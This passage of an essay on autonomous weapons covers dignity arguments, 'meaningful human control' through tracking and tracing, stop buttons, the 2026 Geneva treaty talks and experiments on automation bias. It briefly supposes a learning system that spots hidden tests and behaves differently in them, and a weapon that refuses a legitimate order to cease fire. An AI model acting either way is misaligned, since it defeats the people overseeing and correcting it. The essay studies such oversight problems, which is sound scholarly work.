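A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the respect they show. Simpson and Müller had already argued that attitudes would change, as they did toward supermarket self-checkout machines, which people disliked at first and then got used to. They expect robots to become equally ordinary, so that killing by robot would eventually seem no more disrespectful than killing by artillery.

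Their prediction may be right, but familiarity does not always lead to acceptance. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and governments then agreed to ban its use. If respect depends on convention, a treaty could help establish that killing by machine is unacceptable before armies get used to it.

Amanda Sharkey, who opposes armed robots, advised other opponents in 2019 not to rest their case on dignity alone. She pointed out that the word has several meanings and that other technologies can also offend against dignity. Leveringhaus reviewed the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency in 2022 and concluded that some of them do not distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones. *Is there a right to use military force*, published in the German military ethics journal *Ethik und Militär*, describes the dignity argument as "perhaps more rhetorical than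 substantial" until someone defines dignity.

A narrower definition of dignity might help. It could include a claim not to be killed merely because one's appearance matched a pattern that nobody had examined. A shot triggered by the victim's limp would then violate dignity, but a shot at an attacker because he was aiming a rifle at the hut would not. This definition is easier to apply, but it no longer covers every killing by a machine.

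The dignity argument also supports a more limited ban than Sparrow's argument about responsibility, because it gives no reason to forbid a system that only shoots down incoming missiles. After a United Nations conference in November 2026 failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, the ICRC urged countries to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A treaty on those terms would forbid the checkpoint robot from targeting people, however accurate it was, but might allow a robot that destroyed empty vehicles.

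## What meaningful human control requires

A treaty that barred robots from targeting people would still allow other autonomous weapons, and governments would have to agree on how much control people must keep over them. The usual demand is for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 helped introduce. The phrase won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that engineers could design for.

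They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on controls nothing important. A person may also have real influence over a machine but misunderstand what it can do, or be unable to respond properly under pressure. A government can't solve this by naming somebody as responsible, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, and the capacity and opportunity to act otherwise.

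Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone outside who needs help may recognise the reason to go out but be unable to. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else implanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act. They derive two conditions from this, tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

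### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behavior responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and would still do so if the circumstances were different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge. Suppose you see Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer goes on to win this year's match. Your belief is true and justified, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost, so you didn't know that he had won.

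For the checkpoint robot, tracking the facts means that two statements hold across a wide range of scenes:

- If the person were an attacker, the robot would classify him as one.
- If the person were not an attacker, the robot would not classify him as one.

A good record does not prove either statement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was reacting to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A robot that shoots an attacker because of his limp fails in the same way. No classifier is right every time, so somebody also has to decide how reliable it must be.

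The robot must track the reasons of the people who design and use it as well as the facts. If a ceasefire begins, the commander no longer has the same reason to attack an approaching fighter. Even with good cameras, a robot that keeps its pre-ceasefire settings would fail to track his reasons.

These reasons must be human, but they don't have to be the operator's. They can belong to designers, lawmakers or commanders, so somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a machine can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for a deliberately unlawful attack, they count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon does what he wants and he is plainly guilty.

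In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the framework is ambiguous about which reasons a system must track. They could be motivating reasons, which move people to act, or normative reasons, which really count for or against an action. He prefers the normative reading. If he is right, the commander's unlawful weapon is arguably not under meaningful control, a verdict closer to what campaigners want. But armies that disagree about which reasons count will then also disagree about which weapons are under meaningful control.

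### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The person responsible need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of good judgment at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for relying on the coin. If a rescue service tells its rubble robot to choose at random which person to leave, whoever approved that rule can be held responsible for the result, even though nobody chose that particular person.

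Airline pilots face a similar problem with collision-avoidance systems, which they normally defer to in an emergency. Van den Hoven argues that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether such a system will let them do what they ought to do. They can't inspect every component, so designers have a matching duty not to make these checks unduly difficult. A company that sold an army a classifier and kept the test results secret would fail in that duty.

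The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the machine and their own responsibility, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the programmers know that the checkpoint robot often mistakes crutches for rifles, but assume the army will deal with it. The commander knows he will have to answer for any deaths, but he has little training and thinks the robot rarely makes mistakes. Nobody meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody intended harm. Training the commander could close the gap without changing the robot.

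Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on how much such a commander would have to consider. This includes the weapon's accuracy compared with human-operated weapons, its ability to comply with the law on that particular battlefield, and the risk that an enemy could take over its software. The commander would also need to know whether anyone could deactivate the weapon immediately and how well its operators were trained.

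Scholars disagree about whether a person must also decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro thinks so. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures properly before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from a distance in time and space, but they doubt existing procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapons they deploy.

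### Four ways to run the checkpoint

Tracking and tracing can come apart from each other, and neither depends simply on whether somebody presses a button:

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained soldier has two seconds to approve a shot when the screen reads "armed", and nobody in the chain of design and command understands how unreliable the label is | Not met | Not met |
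| A trained commander wants to stop only attackers, knows that the robot confuses crutches with rifles, and posts it on a farm road anyway | Not met | Met |
| The robot judges well in every scene so far but keeps learning, and nobody understands what it might do next | Perhaps met | Not met |
| The robot may fire only at someone who is shooting at the hut, testers have established its limits, and a trained soldier supervises it | Met | Met |

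In the first arrangement, a soldier is in the loop for every shot, but he responds to the robot's label and has no time to look at the person. If the robot labels a crutch as a weapon, he will press the button just as he would for a rifle.

In the last arrangement, the soldier is only on the loop and might never press anything. The robot still meets both conditions, because being under fire is a reason the commander himself would give for shooting, and he knows what the robot will do. Under this rule, the soldiers in the hut must accept the risk of the attacker's first shot. A commander who won't accept that risk needs a robot that can recognise an attack before it begins, which is much harder to build and test.

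Designers can also change a robot's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists. The army could move the farmers' path away from the checkpoint, or close the road at dusk with a concrete barrier, so that the robot rarely meets a person it can't classify.

### How moral competence affects control

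A morally competent robot should be better at tracking. For example, it could notice that a man does not react to a loud horn, work out that he may be deaf, and ask a soldier what to do. If the robot represents its norms explicitly, it may also make tracing easier, because a commander or an inspector can read the norms before deployment.

Learned competence is more of a problem. A robot controlled by a large neural network might handle unfamiliar scenes better than any list of rules, yet its commander might have no idea how it would treat a funeral procession or a boy with a toy gun. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, such a robot is not under meaningful human control, however intelligent and responsive it is. They compare it to a person under psychological manipulation, whose behavior responds to someone else's reasons instead of their own. A landmine has the opposite defect,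 since anyone can foresee what it will do but it doesn't respond to reasons.

Tracing does not require anyone to predict every choice a robot makes. An officer can't predict everything an experienced sergeant will do, but may know very well what the sergeant would never do. A commander could have similar knowledge of a robot if a small, verified program blocked every shot outside certain limits. The commander would be just as responsible for using the robot even if its choices within those limits were unexpected.

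Learning after deployment is harder to reconcile with tracing because the test results apply to an earlier version of the robot. If the army updates the software in June, what a commander learned in training in March may no longer be accurate. The army would have to stop the robot from learning between tests and retrain its commanders after each important change, which would lose some of the benefit of a machine that learns.

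### When a robot refuses an order

Briggs and Scheutz built a robot that could refuse some orders, and a weapon could have a similar check for unlawful ones. Suppose the person at the checkpoint raises both hands and an officer orders the robot to shoot anyway. If the robot refuses, the officer has lost control of it in the ordinary sense, but it may still be under meaningful human control because it follows the reasons of the lawmakers who forbade attacks on people who surrender. Tracing is also possible if the engineers and generals who approved the refusal mechanism understand how it works and answer for it. The refusal shifts power from the officer to other people rather than to the robot.

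This is reassuring only if those other people deserve the power. A government that wanted to fire on demonstrators could program its robots to reject a humane officer's order to hold back. The robot may also refuse by mistake. If it wrongly detects raised hands during a real attack, the soldiers in the hut could die.

A robot's refusal to shoot is much safer for human control than its refusal to stop. If it won't shoot, a soldier can still use his own rifle and answer for it, but if it won't stop shooting, there may be nothing anyone can do in time. Designers therefore have good reason to let a weapon refuse to use force, but not to let it refuse a legitimate order to cease fire. The weapon should also report each refusal to someone outside the unit of the officer who gave the order. Otherwise, the officer could keep giving it new false information until it accepted the order.

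A stop order is more complicated for a rescue robot. If the rubble robot is holding up a slab, cutting its power could crush the person underneath. The order should put the robot in the safest available state, which here means holding still.

The same problem arises in civilian life when a drunk father whose child is having a seizure wants to take over from his self-driving car. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to turn the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that switch between a human driver and a computer. A car that refuses to let the father drive responds to the reasons behind drunk-driving law, but if it continues to its original destination, it fails to respond to the seizure, the strongest reason in the situation. A better car would refuse to let him drive and take them both to the hospital.

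### Why an emergency stop may come too late

Many proposals for human control include a button that stops the machine. It prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm

Suppose the soldier at the checkpoint needs two seconds to notice that something is wrong and three to decide, and the robot needs half a second to stop. Stopping the robot then takes 5.5 seconds. If the robot fires two seconds after it mistakes the farmer for an attacker, the stop button can prevent only later shots.

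Some researchers have looked for ways to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. In *The "Big Red Button" Is Too Late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz object that this approach focuses on the point at which the system has already gone wrong. They propose testing the system's conduct continually, before it goes wrong. An "ethical core" would generate scenarios and check the system's decisions in a simulated world, where mistakes hurt nobody. The system must not be able to detect the tests, or it might learn to behave differently in them.

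Before each night at the checkpoint, for example, the robot's software could go through several hundred simulated nights with farmers, children and attackers. If it shot a farmer in any of them, the core would lock the weapon and alert the commander before any real farmer was in danger.

Arnold and Scheutz are right that an off button is a poor main defense, but their alternative, hidden tests in simulation, also has limits. The simulations can include only what the scenario generator can produce, so they may leave out the unusual posture or reflection that causes a real mistake. Hiding the tests also becomes harder as systems get better at recognising them. An army would still need a button for failures the tests missed. But the tests would contribute more to tracing than the button would, because a commander who has studied the results knows much more about the robot than one who only knows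 how to turn it off.

### What the official standards require

The US directive on autonomous weapons does not say what levels of human judgment are "appropriate", and US officials have argued that this depends on the weapon and the situation. The use of "judgment" rather than "control" also matters, because a commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what happens. Vignard, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, calls judgment the "more passive" idea. The directive does require realistic testing and suitable training, which help with tracing.

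These requirements may not survive the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, notes that his 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a plan to accelerate the Pentagon's use of AI. By contrast, a global commission of experts had recommended a few months earlier that armies build in human responsibility from design and testing through to oversight in the field, which comes close to the tracing condition.

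Companies that supply the software may have their own standards. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, saying current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and it designated the company a supply-chain risk. In tracking terms, they disagreed about whether a military system should respond to its maker's reasons when these conflict with the army's.

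The ICRC wants states to ensure that "humans retain control over the use of force", according to a statement reported in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. In its 2021 position, it recommends limiting the types of target for autonomous weapons it would not prohibit, as well as the duration, area and scale of their use. It also recommends keeping these weapons away from civilians and ensuring that people can supervise and deactivate them in time. Such limits are more useful than the word "appropriate" because an inspector could check, for example, whether a weapon was confined to one valley for one hour. They also support tracking, since they keep the weapon in conditions it can handle.

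The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report contains elements for a possible international instrument but leaves its legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as non-binding. Drafts the experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer, but it lets each state decide what suits the context.

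The European Union has more detailed rules for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. These requirements cover much of the knowledge that tracing requires, but the ability to override a system is of little use when the overseer has no time to act.

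The Act classifies AI for emergency calls and emergency triage as high-risk, so it would probably cover a system like Corti. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, and cars come under separate vehicle rules. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

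### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main forum for international rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. It already has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations to start. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. A French researcher quoted in the same report says China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

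The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, starting from the experts' elements. On the first day, Russia objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, and the conference could not adopt an agenda.

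Early on November 21, the member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The group of experts will do this work and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, A News reported. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said states would decide only at the end whether to make the text binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

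News reports differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. According to an Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, while advocacy groups attributed most of the obstruction to Russia. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026) adds Israel to the countries whose opposition weakened the agreement. All three countries had voted against the October resolution, so none of these accounts is implausible. But consensus decisions leave no record of votes, and a country's position in New York does not prove which words it rejected in Geneva. The clearest evidence concerns Russia's objection on the opening day.

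A binding treaty is possible under the new mandate but not guaranteed. If states adopt a protocol in 2028, it will bind only those that accept it, and the countries most opposed to negotiations include some of the leading developers of these weapons. The wording on human control will matter as much as the legal form. If the protocol uses a phrase like "context-appropriate", one army could require a soldier to approve every shot a robot fires at a checkpoint, while another could claim that its commander exercised enough control by posting the robot there.

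## Whether human oversight works in practice

Requiring a soldier to approve every shot protects civilians only if the soldier notices when the robot is wrong. Several research teams have tested whether people notice such mistakes. They ask participants to make a decision, show them a machine's advice, and record whether the participants change their minds.

The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It can cause errors of commission, as when a soldier shoots a farmer because the screen reads "armed", and errors of omission, as when the soldier misses a real attacker because the robot raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS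 Vincennes as an example. By its account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

### When changing one's mind makes sense

Following a machine's advice is not always a mistake. Suppose a soldier answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, a machine answers it correctly with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

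q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When the soldier and the machine disagree, the machine is more likely to be right if its accuracy, q, is greater than the soldier's, p. If the soldier is right 65 percent of the time and the machine 80 percent, the machine is right in 68 percent of their disagreements, so he should usually give way. If the machine is only guessing (q = 0.5), it is right in 35 percent of them, and he should keep his answer. A good supervisor therefore needs a fair idea of both accuracy rates. His errors also need to be independent of the machine's, because if both rely on the same blurred picture, they will often be wrong together.

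### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to random advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each. Every picture was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random, but they did not know its responses were random. Participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

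| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference in the second experiment. People changed their identification in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and in 65 percent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text.

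Participants' initial confidence averaged only about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who did not. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them who had been right. Deferring would have been sensible if the robot had been as good as they thought, but they were wrong to credit it with a skill it had never shown.

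Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously. But the researchers acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. It mostly tests memory, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint can usually look again.

### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to military work. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In ten more rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The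 researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and probably in around 45 percent of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them. Advice that is right only by chance agrees with the first answer about half the time, and people seldom abandon an answer that an adviser has just confirmed. Including those rounds makes the rate seem far lower than in Holbrook's experiments.

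With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was highest, at 25 percent, for people with a moderate background in AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. However, their main measure, switching, also includes people who corrected a mistake.

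In 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves. The cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following the AI when it was wrong, against 18 percent for the comparison group. As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, good or bad, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 percent. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in testing, as sensible users should.

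Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the two groups also took part three years apart, and cadets lack the experience of officers with years of service.

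They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably inflated. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds. The published total of 516 is close to that, so it seems to include rounds in which correct advice confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right all along would then count as averse.

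### A rifle or a camera

In 2024 Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales tested a different kind of advice, the labels that a vision system puts on objects on a screen. In their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, which the Australian Army funded, trainee officers acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched clips of about 20 seconds. Some clips showed a person with either a rifle or a camera, and others showed a person with either a gun or a phone. The label was correct, incorrect or missing.

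The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the 54 trainees in the first round. The researchers suspected the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect. Trainees decided correctly in 78 percent of the clear clips and 69 percent of the blurred ones.

In the clear clips, the trainees had an estimated 94 percent chance of deciding correctly about a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance if the same person held a camera, which had an unusual shape. With blurred pictures, the chance in the camera case fell to 20 percent. Most trainees shot the person holding the camera, and a correct label did not significantly reduce this error.

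Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They base this on the clear clips, for which they report 96 percent accuracy for withholding fire and 69 percent for shooting. These figures fit the other results only if they are percentages of the trainees' decisions to hold fire or to shoot. In that case, the trainees were nearly always right when they held fire, but almost a third of their shots were at someone who posed no threat.

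A trainee who believed a correct label could have spared the person with the camera. But incorrect labels were as common as correct ones, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake, which was reasonable because a label that is wrong half the time deserves no weight. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a system that is right 95 times in 100. A round with 27 people is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Trainees said that 45 percent of the incorrect labels in the blurred clips had made their decisions worse.

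### Why the results differ

| Study | What people had to go on | Did they learn about errors? | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | No | Changed 58 to 67% of identifications after a disagreement |
| Horowitz and Kahn | A partly hidden aircraft, seen for 7 or 10 seconds | Only in practice | Changed 23% of answers, with or without a disagreement |
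| Kahn and colleagues (cadets, easier rounds) | An aircraft they could identify from a guide | Only in practice | About 8% chance of following wrong AI advice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | A video of about 20 seconds | Often, by seeing a wrong label | None that was significant |

These results are compatible if people defer when they have little evidence of their own and rely on their own judgment when they think they can see the answer. Horowitz and Kahn found some of this pattern in a single study: people switched more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. The form of the advice may also matter, because Holbrook's robot openly contradicted people and then made them answer again, whereas a label on a screen is easy to ignore.

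Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is right, though. The Australian trainees remained confident even when they made the wrong decision. At the checkpoint, a soldier who has just woken up and sees a blurred figure may defer to the robot, as Holbrook's participants did, while one who has watched the road for an hour may be certain that the shovel is a rifle and ignore a correct warning that it isn't.

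Human oversight can also weaken as machines become more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its supervisor catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. An improved version is wrong in only 10 cases, but the supervisor has come to trust it and catches one, leaving nine. The improved machine is safer, but the supervisor now contributes almost nothing to that safety.

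### Advice about what is right

So far the advice has been about facts, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. A machine could also advise people on moral choices, as the rubble robot would if it recommended saving the child.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied moral advice given to 62 US military cadets, who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million. After they chose, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

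Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot was about as persuasive as the human, with 20 of 41 changing after its advice and 10 of 21 after the human's. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original answer.

Since the dilemma has no agreed answer, changing one's mind wasn't an error, and some cadets may have learned something from both recommendations. Some of the changes may also have come from being asked again, because no group answered three times without advice. Still, the last piece of advice had a worrying amount of influence. If the rubble robot recommends digging only toward the child, the team leader may never consider the case for the older adult. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting competing values together, so the robot could instead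 report the strongest reason for digging in each direction.

DARPA's In the Moment program matched triage algorithms to the attributes of human decision-makers and studied whether clinicians would delegate decisions to the algorithms. Willingness to delegate matters because a medic who distrusts an algorithm will not use it in an emergency. But Holbrook's participants were willing to follow a robot that was guessing, so a program of this kind also has to measure how patients fare. An algorithm that resembles the medic who supervises it may also miss the same things she does, which would make her less able to catch its mistakes.

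### Losing the skill to check

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a slower danger, moral deskilling. They regard ethical decision-making as a skill that includes noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting on the result. Someone who keeps leaving these decisions to a machine may lose the skill and then have to rely on the machine. People may also defer to a machine to share the guilt if things go wrong, a motive the researchers call moral buffering. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers' experiments did not measure either.

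In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. In one experiment, the errors did not decrease, and they extended to ambiguous items. This suggests that participants had learned the AI's faulty rule rather than lost a skill through disuse. Either way, an army can't assume that soldiers who are used to working with a robot will judge well when it breaks down.

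### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense missiles hit friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. As Horowitz and Kahn summarize the investigations, the causes included failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the accidents.

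Blaming the accidents simply on gullible operators is therefore misleading, because their organization had made trust in the machine its normal procedure. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organization, and teaching individual operators about automation bias won't prevent them, though the operators may still be blamed.

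### How long people spend on a target

Public evidence about how carefully people check machine-generated targets is much weaker. Israel has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* article, say this was probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept. Their correction also relies on press reporting, so it does not establish how long operators took.

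If the later account is right, the most important human decision was how much confidence to require, and it was made before any operator looked at a name. If commanders accept every recommendation with at least 90 percent confidence, and the confidence figures are accurate, up to 100 of every 1,000 people accepted could be the wrong targets. An operator who sees only the data the algorithm used will struggle to identify them, however much time he has.

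American accounts are mostly about speed. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These figures don't show how long anyone spent checking a target. An army could use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them, and the United States attacked thousands in Iran within a short period.

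### What a human check needs

How much the soldier at the checkpoint helps depends heavily on how often he defers to the robot. Suppose the robot wrongly flags ten farmers over several months, and the soldier would recognize eight of them as harmless on his own. If he defers in two-thirds of these disagreements, roughly as Holbrook's participants did, he saves about three farmers, compared with about seven if he defers in one out of ten.

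The operator needs time to form his own view. None of these experiments varied time separately from difficulty, so they don't show how many seconds are enough. An army can still give him more time by having the robot wake him when a person first appears on the road instead of when the robot is ready to fire.

The person overseeing the robot also needs independent information, such as a second camera, a searchlight or a clear view from the door, so that he isn't merely approving the robot's label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. The evidence they cite for such measures comes from a task about planning healthy meals. Their own participants recorded an answer before the robot spoke, so answering first is clearly not enough.

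Training should cover the particular robot and the conditions in which it fails. A soldier who knows that the robot confuses crutches with rifles at dusk, for example, has a reason to look again. A short general course on AI might not help. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, though their study didn't test any course.

Knowing this is of little use unless he has the authority to refuse. His commander must accept that he will sometimes refuse wrongly and put the soldiers in the hut at risk. If the army reprimands him for each delay but never for approving a bad shot, he will learn to approve shots.

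Finally, he needs to find out when he and the robot were wrong. This is difficult because a dead man whom the robot labeled "armed" may stay in the records as an attacker unless someone checks what he was carrying. The army should investigate every shooting and record every refusal, including what happened to the person afterwards. It could also stage occasional false alarms with actors and a disabled weapon, so that soldiers who supervise a very reliable robot still practice catching its mistakes.
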